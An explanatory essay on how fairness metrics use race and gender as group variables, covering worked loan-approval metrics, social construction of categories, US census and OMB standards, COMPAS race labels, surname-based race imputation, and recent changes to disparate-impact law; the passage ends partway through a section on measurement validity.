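# Race and gender as variables in fairness metrics, and whether the same problem arises for harm and user intent

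## How fairness metrics use race and gender

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, courts use them to estimate who will commit another crime, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. Researchers usually check such an algorithm by computing a fairness metric, a number that compares its decisions or errors across groups, most often racial groups or men and women. The difference that the metric measures between groups is called a disparity.

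To compute a disparity between groups, researchers need to know which group each person belongs to. The dataset stores this in a column called the group variable, which many papers write as A. Since the late 2010s, critics have objected that datasets record race and gender as fixed traits of individuals, like blood type, when they are categories that societies make and keep remaking. Defenders answer that without the column, nobody can detect discrimination. A similar worry arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, where researchers try to define harm and user intent in ways a machine can compute.

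*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) recounts a hospital audit that gives the defenders a good example. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a tool that US health systems applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The tool used a patient's expected health-care costs as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients faced more barriers to care and so tended to cost less, which led the tool to underestimate how sick they were. The audit needed data on patients' race to show that Black patients made up only 17.7% of those the tool picked for extra care, and that correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%.

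### Three metrics on one set of loans

In the usual notation, Y stands for what a person would actually do and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") for what the algorithm decides. In a lending example, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the loan, and A is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group.

An algorithm can use A as an input when it makes a decision, or an auditor can use A afterwards to sort the decisions by group. Some lenders and courts leave A out of the inputs and hope that this is enough to make the decisions fair. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. It often fails because other inputs, such as an address, correlate with race. The metrics below need A only for the audit.

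Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 280 | 180 |
| Would repay, refused | 70 | 70 |
| Would not repay, approved | 20 | 20 |
| Would not repay, refused | 130 | 230 |

A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The example simply assumes that knowledge.

**Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups:

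P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of approval given membership of group 0. The lender approves 300 of 500 people in group 0 (60%) and 200 of 500 in group 1 (40%), a disparity of 20 percentage points. Many practitioners relax the condition and require only that the lower rate be at least 80% of the higher one, which matches the four-fifths rule in US discrimination law. Here the ratio is 67%, so the lender fails that test too. Demographic parity ignores Y, so, as Carey and Wu point out, a lender could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other.

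**Equalized odds** brings Y in. It requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and also among people who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, the quantity is the true positive rate, which is 280/350 (80%) in group 0 and 180/250 (72%) in group 1. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, which is 20/150 (13.3%) in group 0 and 20/250 (8%) in group 1. A false positive benefits a loan applicant, who gets money that a better-informed lender would have refused, so group 0 does better on both rates.

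**Predictive parity** turns the conditional around. Among the people whom the lender approved, the same share should repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

In group 0, 280 of the 300 approved applicants would repay (93.3%), compared with 180 of 200 in group 1 (90%). The gap is small, and it could be read as bias in the opposite direction from the gap in approvals. A lender under criticism could cite the higher default rate among approved members of group 1 as a sign that it had been more lenient with them.

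These results conflict for a reason that goes deeper than one lender's conduct. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of approved applicants who would repay. Among approved applicants, the ratio of non-payers to payers is (1 − PPV)/PPV. The same ratio is also FPR × (1 − p) divided by TPR × p. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

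FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

In the example, p is 0.7 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. If both groups had the same TPR and the same PPV, their false positive rates would have to differ because p differs, unless the lender made no false approvals. Suppose the lender gives group 1 the same error rates as group 0. It then approves 200 of the 250 who would repay and about 33 of the 250 who would not. Equalized odds now holds, but PPV in group 1 drops to 85.7%, so the gap in predictive parity grows from 3.3 points to 7.6. The approval rates still differ by 13.3 points. Carey and Wu report that researchers have proved several results of this kind, and that the usual exceptions are groups with equal base rates or an algorithm that makes no errors.

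Much of the early research on fairness metrics dealt with such conflicts and took A as given. In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes observed that researchers paid comparatively little attention to how the group labels had been assigned, or to why and by whom certain groups were protected. The formulas assume that every applicant has exactly one value of A and that the value is correct. Sorting the same 1,000 people by a different rule may change every count in the table. The formulas are also the same whether A stands for race or gender, and a gender column usually has just two values.

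### What "socially constructed" means

The critics' central claim is that race and gender are socially constructed. People use "socially constructed" loosely, and much of the dispute depends on what the claim implies.

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that calling a thing socially constructed means at least that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is, because the nature of things did not make it inevitable. Many people who say this also believe that the thing is bad, and some believe that we should get rid of it or change it radically, but those further claims need their own arguments. Someone can accept that racial categories are contingent and still want banks to record them.

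Something can be socially constructed and still be real. National borders are products of human decisions, but they can still stop a traveller without papers. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), which draws on Hacking, stresses that historical events and political power shaped race and could have shaped it differently, but that its material effects are large. People also cannot freely choose which constructed categories they belong to, since others do much of the classifying. Nor does calling a category constructed deny bodily differences. Skin colour varies whatever anyone believes, but social practice determines which differences are used to sort people into kinds.

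Hacking added that people, unlike rocks or quarks, can learn how they have been classified and change their behavior as a result. The category may then need revising. He called this a looping effect.

In *Ontology and Social Construction* (1995), Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who has written on both gender and race, distinguished two meanings of "constructed". Something is causally constructed if social factors help to bring it about or make it the way it is. It is constitutively constructed if we have to mention social factors to define it. A seedless grape is causally constructed because growers bred it, but a botanist can describe it completely without mentioning them. Being a landlord is constitutively constructed because it means having a certain relation to property and tenants, which can't be discovered by inspecting the person's body.

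Almost everyone accepts that race and gender involve some causal construction. For instance, poverty and segregation affect people's health, and expectations affect which jobs women and men apply for. More people dispute the constitutive claim, which holds that social relations are part of what race or gender is.

Philosophers disagree about whether social position is part of what race is. On a thin view, race is a matter of appearance and ancestry. Michael Hardimon's "minimalist" concept, for example, defines a race as a group with a distinctive pattern of visible physical features, a common ancestry peculiar to its members, and an origin in a distinct part of the world. On this view, people have a race independently of any discrimination they face. On a thick view, social position is part of race itself. Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) defines a racialized group as one whose members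 occupy a subordinate or privileged position, and whom others single out for that treatment by real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry from a certain region. It defines gender similarly, but with features that people take as evidence of a female or male role in reproduction.

Benthall and Haynes hold a thick view of race. They describe race in the United States as a system of ranked statuses, and say a person is white partly because of the rules society uses to decide who counts as white.

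Thick definitions have odd consequences. On Haslanger's account, a society that abolished its racial hierarchy would no longer contain races, even though its people would look the same as before. Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that Haslanger's account of gender leaves out trans women whom the people around them do not see and treat as women. Thin definitions are difficult to apply because appearance and ancestry vary by degrees and do not fix where one race ends and the next begins, so people have to draw the line. Different countries have drawn it in different places.

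The choice between the thin and thick views matters for a fairness metric because it changes what column A records. On the thin view, A records a trait that exists before any employer or lender reacts to it, while on the thick view, A partly records how a society treats the person.

### Where the categories come from

Most people who build a dataset copy its race and gender categories from a form rather than deriving them from a philosophical theory. In the United States, these categories usually originated with the federal government.

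The first US census, in 1790, sorted people into free white males (above and below the age of 16), free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. Benthall and Haynes trace how the non-white categories changed afterwards. The censuses of 1870 and 1880 counted people of mixed ancestry as "mulatto", and the 1890 census added "quadroon" for people with one Black grandparent. The 1900 census counted all of these people as "Negro". The census used "mulatto" again in 1910 and 1920, then dropped it for good in 1930, in line with the rule that a single African ancestor made a person Black. A family's recorded race could therefore change twice in a generation because the census categories had changed.

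Before 1960, census enumerators went door to door and usually decided each person's race themselves. The 1960 census began asking people to identify their own race, after the Census Bureau had found large undercounts of non-white people in 1950 and while the civil rights movement was pressing for change. Hanna and colleagues quote the sociologist Matthew Snipp, who called the switch a "fundamental redefinition of race." That seems right, because the operationalization of race (the procedure for turning the concept into recorded data) changed from a stranger's judgment of appearance to a person's own sense of belonging, which is only one of several aspects of race that a form might record. The category names carried over, so readers of the census tables could easily miss the change.

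Standards for the whole federal government followed in 1977, in a directive from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) compares the directive's successive versions. The 1977 version listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. Agencies could also use a combined list of five categories, with Hispanic alongside the races. For people of mixed background, the directive prescribed "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community." It relied on community recognition in these cases even though the census had begun asking people to classify themselves seventeen years earlier.

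The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method but allowed observers to classify people where that was more practical. It also put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories and let people choose more than one race. The option to choose more than one race has had large effects on the statistics. According to Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, the number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. Demographic change cannot explain an increase of that size in ten years. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of it to better question design, coding and processing.

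In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (2024) revised the standards again. A single question now covers race and ethnicity, people may tick several answers, and agencies must by default collect more detail than the minimum. Middle Eastern or North African, previously part of White, became its own category, which brought the minimum number of categories to seven. One reason for the change was that many Hispanic and Middle Eastern respondents had been ticking "some other race". *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically, so the official standard agrees with the critics that the categories are constructed.

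### How far the 2024 standard has got

By late 2026 the 2024 standard was officially in force, but agencies' adoption of it had stalled. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) gave agencies six more months, until March 2026, to submit their adoption plans. The same announcement moved the final compliance date from March to September 2029, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins noted. In December 2025 the US chief statistician, Mark Calabria, disclosed that the Trump administration had begun a new review of the standards and of how the previous administration had approved them. Calabria said the review did not prejudge any outcome, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then postponed the agencies' plans by another year, to March 2027.

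The most concrete retreat came in May 2026, when the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households. It announced in a supplement to a federal listing that it would keep the 1997 standards (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). Two weeks later the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's director, Russell Vought, attacked the directive as an apparatus for classifying citizens by race and accused its users of "race essentialism." Academic critics of fairness metrics, at the opposite end of politics, make a similar charge, but they mostly want the categories recorded with more care, whereas the think tank regards the whole scheme as a foundation for state racism.

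In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The Bureau wrote in *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that the count "should be colorblind". The public had submitted 149,928 comments by the time the comment period closed on November 2, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026). An outside analysis of about the first 52,000 found that 86% opposed the proposal, though people who comment on a federal docket are not a random sample. The Bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by April 1, 2027. A separate proposal would end the reports that US employers file on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports cover roughly 50 million workers, according to *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026).

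The federal government would still have race data under the census proposal. Contreras explains that the Census Bureau could ask about race in other surveys and draw on government records, which it already combines to assign a race to people in administrative data. The Bureau has not said whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030. Civil rights groups object that this would let the government decide what race people are. If they are right about the plan, it would partly undo the change of 1960, because the Bureau would assign race from a database as enumerators once did in person. Their objection is about who can legitimately assign race, so it would hold even if the records matched most people's own answers.

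### The labels in the COMPAS data

Researchers may know little about their group variable, even in a well-known dataset such as the COMPAS data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, about 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended the tool, and other researchers found that it satisfied predictive parity. Both sides calculated correctly, but they used metrics that conflict whenever groups reoffend at different recorded rates, for the reason shown in the loan example.

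COMPAS did not take race as an input. The race column came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which identified defendants as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked 343 cases as "Other". The list resembles the federal one, but it treats Hispanic as a race and has no category for Pacific Islanders. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the list may go back to the 1977 directive. They asked Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, how the county had determined each defendant's race. Larson replied in August 2019 that he did not know.

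Police forces have no common method for recording race. Some ask the person, some copy state records, and some leave it to the officer filling in the form. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told Hanna and colleagues that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. Asking the defendants in the COMPAS data to report their own race would not have solved this problem either, because other research links the race people report to their history of arrests, and all of these defendants had been arrested.

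Benthall and Haynes conclude that racial statistics deserve the same scrutiny as the algorithm, and that bias is far more likely to enter through human judgments about the data than through the model. The COMPAS case supports the first claim better than the second, because nobody has shown that the sheriff's labels were wrong. Purely random mislabelling would also tend to narrow a gap between two groups, so it poorly explains one as wide as 45% against 23%. Labels that depended on a defendant's record or neighbourhood could distort the gap in either direction. ProPublica compared people whom a sheriff's office had recorded as Black with people whom it had recorded as white. That may be close to the right comparison for studying how the justice system treats people it sees as Black if officers judged race by eye, but not if they copied it from an old driving licence.

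## The case for keeping fixed categories

ProPublica's reporters did not know how the Broward County Sheriff's Office had decided each defendant's race, but without the race column in the data they could not have compared Black and white defendants. People who use the standard categories unchanged usually argue from cases like this one, and they need not think the categories are natural. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how the professional network LinkedIn checks its AI systems for racial bias. They call race an "admittedly socially-constructed" concept but measure it anyway, because otherwise LinkedIn could not detect or correct such a bias.

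### What labels make visible

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that collecting more data is always the answer, but they acknowledge that almost every proposed method for detecting algorithmic discrimination needs group labels. Companies that lack labels often learn of a problem only when users complain in public, and then patch it. For instance, after Google's photo service tagged Black people as gorillas, the company removed the tag.

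The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but most state and local data collection often left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these gaps largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved. No individual patient could have noticed the pattern, just as a refused loan applicant cannot see the other 999 decisions.

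An auditor needs some categories, and defenders of the familiar ones argue that these are the categories people use when they discriminate. A landlord can turn away Black tenants without having a theory of race, and an investigator who hopes to catch the landlord has to sort the applicants in roughly the same way. The argument works on either the thin or the thick view of race, since it requires only that people are treated differently according to the category.

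Fixed categories also let researchers compare one decade with another. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against workplace discrimination, has made larger employers report each year how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in broad job categories. These records lose much of their value if the race and gender categories keep changing. For example, a researcher who compared the multiracial counts from 2010 and 2020 without accounting for the redesigned census question would mistake its effects for a change in the population. Defenders of fixed categories can reasonably oppose even a better question for this reason. Still, people can change which box they tick, so the makeup of a group can shift even when the categories stay the same.

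In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) quotes the agency's view that it does not need the data to enforce the law and that the burden on employers outweighs the benefit. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, also argued that the reports may encourage stereotyping and push employers to discriminate in order to diversify. But *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) notes that the EEOC has historically used the data to set its enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Lucas's concern may be a good reason to restrict how employers respond to the data, but it does not show that the EEOC could find the same patterns without the reports.

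### Sex as a biological fact

Many people believe that sex is a biological fact, which is a stronger defence of the category than calling it a useful convention. On this view, males and females differ in the kind of reproductive cell their bodies develop to produce, sperm or eggs. The same difference exists in animals that have no laws or customs, so humans discovered it rather than created it. People who hold this view can still accept that societies invent much of what they expect of men and women. If this view is right, a column that records sex can describe a fact about bodies, and at most gender is socially constructed.

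The US government adopted a version of this view on January 20, 2025, in the executive order *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism* (2025). The order defines sex as a person's "immutable biological classification as either male or female". It defines a female as a person who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, and a male as one who belongs, at conception, to the sex that produces the small one. Federal forms that ask for sex must list only male or female, and they may not ask about gender identity. Agencies were still rewriting their rules in April 2026, when the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to remove the words "gender" and "gender identity" from its regulations.

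The order directs federal agencies on how to read and apply the law, but it does not settle what sex is. Its definition is hard to apply directly because an embryo produces no reproductive cells at conception, and people do not examine their reproductive cells to fill in a form. The form records what a person reports or what a birth certificate states. Even on the biological view, the column in a dataset is therefore an operationalization of sex. It will agree with the definition for most people, and the doubtful cases will be concentrated among trans people and people with intersex conditions, whose bodies do not fit the typical male or female pattern. The order provides no third value for them, and it requires agencies to withdraw several documents, including federal guidance on supporting intersex students.

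In Britain, the question reached the courts through a Scottish law that set targets for the number of women on public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted trans women as women if they held a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal gender. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance and won. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) explains the unanimous ruling of April 16, 2025, that "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. The court took this to mean sex at birth, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of 'sex'* (2025).

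The judges described their task as interpreting a statute. They reasoned that the Act's provisions on pregnancy make sense only if "woman" has a biological meaning, and that the word must mean the same thing throughout the Act. They added that, as a practical matter, employers and service providers have to be able to tell which groups the law protects, but cannot ask whether someone holds a certificate because that information is private. This is a good argument against defining sex by certificates, but less clearly one for defining it as birth sex, which an employer cannot always observe either.

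The court added that trans people keep their protection against discrimination on the ground of gender reassignment, and that a trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her to be a woman. If an employer assumes a trans woman was born female and underpays her for that reason, a fairness audit that sorts staff by sex at birth would count her among the men and slightly understate the pay gap it was meant to find. Sex at birth would be the wrong variable for her case even if the biological view is entirely correct.

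Race has no comparable defence in official policy, since the federal standard treats its own racial categories as constructed.

### Estimating race from surnames and addresses

Many organizations that want to audit their decisions have no data on race. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about a borrower's race except for home loans, and technology companies often avoid asking because their lawyers worry about privacy and liability. Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law prohibits only asking about race, so an organization may still estimate it, or "impute" it, to look for discrimination. The best-known imputation method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

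BISG combines two facts about a person, a surname and a place of residence. Write r for race, s for surname and g for the place. The method estimates

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / [sum of P(r | s) × P(g | r) over all races]

Suppose a population has only two groups, and census tables show that 60% of people with a particular surname belong to group 0 and 40% to group 1. Based on surname alone, a person with that name has a probability of 0.6 of being in group 0 and 0.4 of being in group 1.

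The next step is to add the address. Suppose that 0.001 of group 0 lives in this person's district, compared with 0.003 of group 1. The second figure means that three in every thousand members of group 1 live in the district, not that group 1 makes up 0.3% of the district's residents.

Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for group 0 and 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012 for group 1. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0018, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Based on the surname alone, group 0 was more likely, but members of group 1 are three times as likely to live in the district, which reversed the estimate.

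The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Osoba and colleagues concede that this is probably false. Patel and Nguyen, for example, are both common surnames among Asian Americans, but families with these names often come from different countries and settle in different places.

An auditor who labels the person as a member of group 1 would be wrong a third of the time, so it is usually better to keep the probabilities and use them as weights. The estimated approval rate for a group is then the sum of its members' probabilities among approved applicants, divided by the sum among all applicants. Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 2/3, 0.9 and 0.1 of belonging to group 1, and the lender approves the first and the third. The estimated approval rate is (2/3 + 0.1)/(2/3 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 46%, for group 1 and (1/3 + 0.9)/(1/3 +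 0.1 + 0.9), or 92.5%, for group 0. Three people are too few to support a conclusion. A larger sample reduces the random error, but the weights can bias the measured gap at any sample size.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer credit, relied on BISG in auto lending. Its best-known case ended in December 2013, when the lender Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million in damages and penalties to settle claims by the CFPB and the Justice Department. Ally let car dealers mark up the interest rate it had set for a borrower's credit risk. The regulators alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid larger markups than white borrowers. Ally's files did not record race, so the CFPB estimated it from names and addresses, and it could hardly have brought the case without such an estimate.

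LinkedIn's system, which Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026, applies the same idea to software that ranks job candidates and other search results. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported their race in a voluntary survey, and those who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. The company first tried to correct for that difference statistically, which gave the right direction of bias, but its size was hard to estimate. LinkedIn therefore combines the survey answers, some of them randomly altered to protect privacy, with BISG estimates based on surnames and ZIP-code areas.

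Two teams then carry out the measurement, one holding the race probabilities and the other holding the ranking system's scores and results. They exchange the data in encrypted form, and the first team adds up the weighted results without being able to read them. Only group totals are decrypted, and the system deletes the data on individuals afterwards. LinkedIn does not assign any member a single race, which largely answers the complaint that a fairness audit has to fix a racial label to each person.

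The categories themselves stay fixed, however. LinkedIn's version of BISG uses 2010 census tables that sort people into White, Black, Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, and Multiple. These categories still combine Asians with Pacific Islanders, although the federal standard separated the two groups in 1997. If the 2030 census drops its race question, anyone who wants newer tables will need another source.

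*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested inferred race against the self-reported race of Uber users who agreed to share it for research. Osoba and colleagues cite the study as evidence that BISG's performance degrades with age. An audit of a service whose users are mostly of one age could therefore mislead even if the method worked tolerably for the country as a whole. Rieke and colleagues regard race as artificial but still hold that race-based inequality deserves attention.

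### What US law still requires

Defenders also point out that discrimination law uses these categories, though that law has changed a good deal since 2025. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, while disparate impact means disproportionately harming a group through a neutral-looking policy without sufficient justification. A disparate-impact claim needs no proof of intent and typically starts from a gap between groups, much like those that fairness metrics measure.

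On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, as the law firm Orrick explains in *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). A president cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect has varied across areas of law.

Credit law has changed the most. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The test had stood since 1977 (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The CFPB argued that the Act lacks the effects-based language found in other statutes, and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history (quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine, *CFPB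 Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). The rule took effect in July. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows them. HUD proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its rules on such claims. If it does, courts will decide the claims without the agency's guidance (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026). The CFPB's change therefore matters most outside housing. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) lists auto finance among the affected areas. The CFPB would now find it very hard to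 bring a case like the one against Ally, since it looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment discrimination statute in 1991, so agencies cannot remove it. The EEOC can still withdraw its compliance guidance, and in October 2026 it sent a proposal to do so to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The proposal appears to cover the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule.

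Several departments have also dropped disparate impact from their rules for programs that receive federal money. The Education Department did so in July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment period. It said the old standard had forced schools into "racial balancing" for fear of enforcement, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New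 Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That risk is real if lenders treat every disparity as a violation, but a disparity alone does not establish liability, because a lender can defend a policy it has good reason to use.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal in all these areas, and comparisons between groups can still help prove it. The legal argument for keeping a group variable therefore still applies, though it has weakened, mostly in federal enforcement. The legal argument for using these particular categories was always weaker, because the Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin but does not specify how many races there are or who belongs to each. Those details came largely from the government's statistical standards.

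A bank might approve 60% of its white applicants but only 30% of those with Middle Eastern backgrounds, whom the standard 2010 categories also count as white. If they make up 2% of the applicants in that category, its overall approval rate is 59.4%. An auditor who compared it with the other categories would almost certainly miss the disparity. To find it, the bank needs a group variable that separates applicants with Middle Eastern backgrounds from other white applicants.

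## The case for measuring the aspect of race or gender that matters

A bank that gives applicants with Middle Eastern backgrounds their own category still has to find out who belongs in it. An applicant might tick "White" on the form while the loan officer, reading her surname, takes her for an Arab. Both labels are reasonable, and the size of the approval gap may depend on which label the auditor uses. Some researchers therefore argue that fairness audits should keep race and gender, but that one fixed column cannot record either. They want auditors to identify and measure the aspect of race or gender that affects the decision they are studying.

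### Five ways to record race

Hanna and colleagues make this case for race. They draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth, who treats race as several variables that often agree but can come apart. Their table, adapted from Roth's, matches each aspect with a method of measurement and the outcomes it suits. In shortened form:

| Aspect | How researchers measure it | Outcomes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question with no list of answers | Voting, political mobilization, social networks, choice of where to live |
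| Self-classification | A form with fixed boxes, like the census | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice, health care |
| Reflected race | A question such as "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify |
| Phenotype (physical appearance) | An interviewer's rating, or measures of features such as skin colour and hair texture | The same outcomes as observed race |

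Identity and self-classification both come from the person, but self-classification is limited to the options on a form. Someone who calls herself Persian when asked an open question may tick "White" on a form that offers nothing closer. Observed race depends on what the observer knows, so Hanna and colleagues separate judgments made at first sight from those made after some interaction. Judgments at first sight suit research on racial profiling, because a police officer choosing which car to stop knows little beyond what they can see. Judgments after some interaction suit research on housing or jobs, where a landlord on the phone hears an accent and a surname.

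Studies that Roth reviewed found that some people reported a different race from the one in their medical records, the one an interviewer assigned them, or the one later listed on their death certificates. The race people report is linked to arrests and, more broadly, to social position. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans who rise in social position may become more likely to report a lighter racial category, while those who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to report a darker one. If prison makes some people more likely to report that they are Black, then part of the difference in imprisonment between self-reported racial groups is an effect of prison itself.

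Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to first ask why race is relevant to the system, then collect several measures of it if they can, and explain their choice when they publish.

### One formula for every group

Hanna and colleagues also object to the formulas. They argue that by making racial groups mathematically comparable, metrics such as demographic parity treat the groups as interchangeable and hide the hierarchy among them. Swapping the two groups' labels doesn't change the condition for demographic parity, so a lender whose approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants fails it by as much as a lender with the opposite gap.

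*Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) develops the charge with examples from test design. One benchmark for language models starts from 16 documented stereotypes, such as the claim that women should not work in science and engineering. Its designers applied every stereotype to every group on their list, so the benchmark also treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype. It can therefore credit a model for rejecting a prejudice that few people hold, since the familiar stereotype associates Asians with STEM.

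Methods for studying race also fail when researchers apply them to gender. The Bogardus scale, which psychologists have used since the 1920s, measures racial prejudice partly by asking whether a person would marry a member of another group. It can't detect sexism in a heterosexual man, who may be willing to marry a woman. Similarly, counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a nonbinary person as both a woman and a man misdescribes them. US courts also apply a stricter test when the government classifies people by race than when it classifies them by sex, so an algorithm that takes group membership as an input might be lawful for sex but not for race.

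Wang asks only that researchers justify reusing a method on a new group, not that they create a separate metric for every group. A wage gap means much the same thing for women as for disabled workers, and reusing an existing method may be the only way an overlooked group gets any attention. On that reading, the criticism applies more to benchmarks than to calculations of disparity. A 20-point gap in loan approvals is a fact about the lender whichever groups are compared, though its causes and remedies may differ a great deal.

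### From a concept to a column

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a method from the social sciences for choosing an aspect well. They separate a construct, such as socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the way it is measured. Computer scientists often treat the two as the same, as the developers of the hospital tool did with needs and costs.

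Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw on the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to describe in more detail how a concept becomes a number. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict. Researchers narrow it to a systematized concept, which is one explicit definition. They then operationalize the definition as a procedure, which they apply to data. Keeping the definition separate from the procedure lets people without technical training debate the definition.

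Suppose a company wants to know whether its résumé-screening software discriminates by gender. The background concept is gender discrimination in hiring, which includes slanted job adverts, hostile interviews and the rejection of transgender applicants. The company has to pick one aspect to measure. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, suggest that the relevant gender for this task is the one a reader would perceive from the résumé. The systematized concept could then be the difference in pass rates, among applicants with similar qualifications, between résumés that recruiters would read as a woman's and those they would read as a man's. (Some philosophers deny that gender can be separated from qualifications in this way.) To operationalize this concept, the auditor asks a sample of recruiters what gender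 they perceive from each résumé and turns their answers into weights, much as BISG does for race.

The auditor should then check the procedure's validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as a matter of degree. They describe seven kinds of validity, three of which matter most here.

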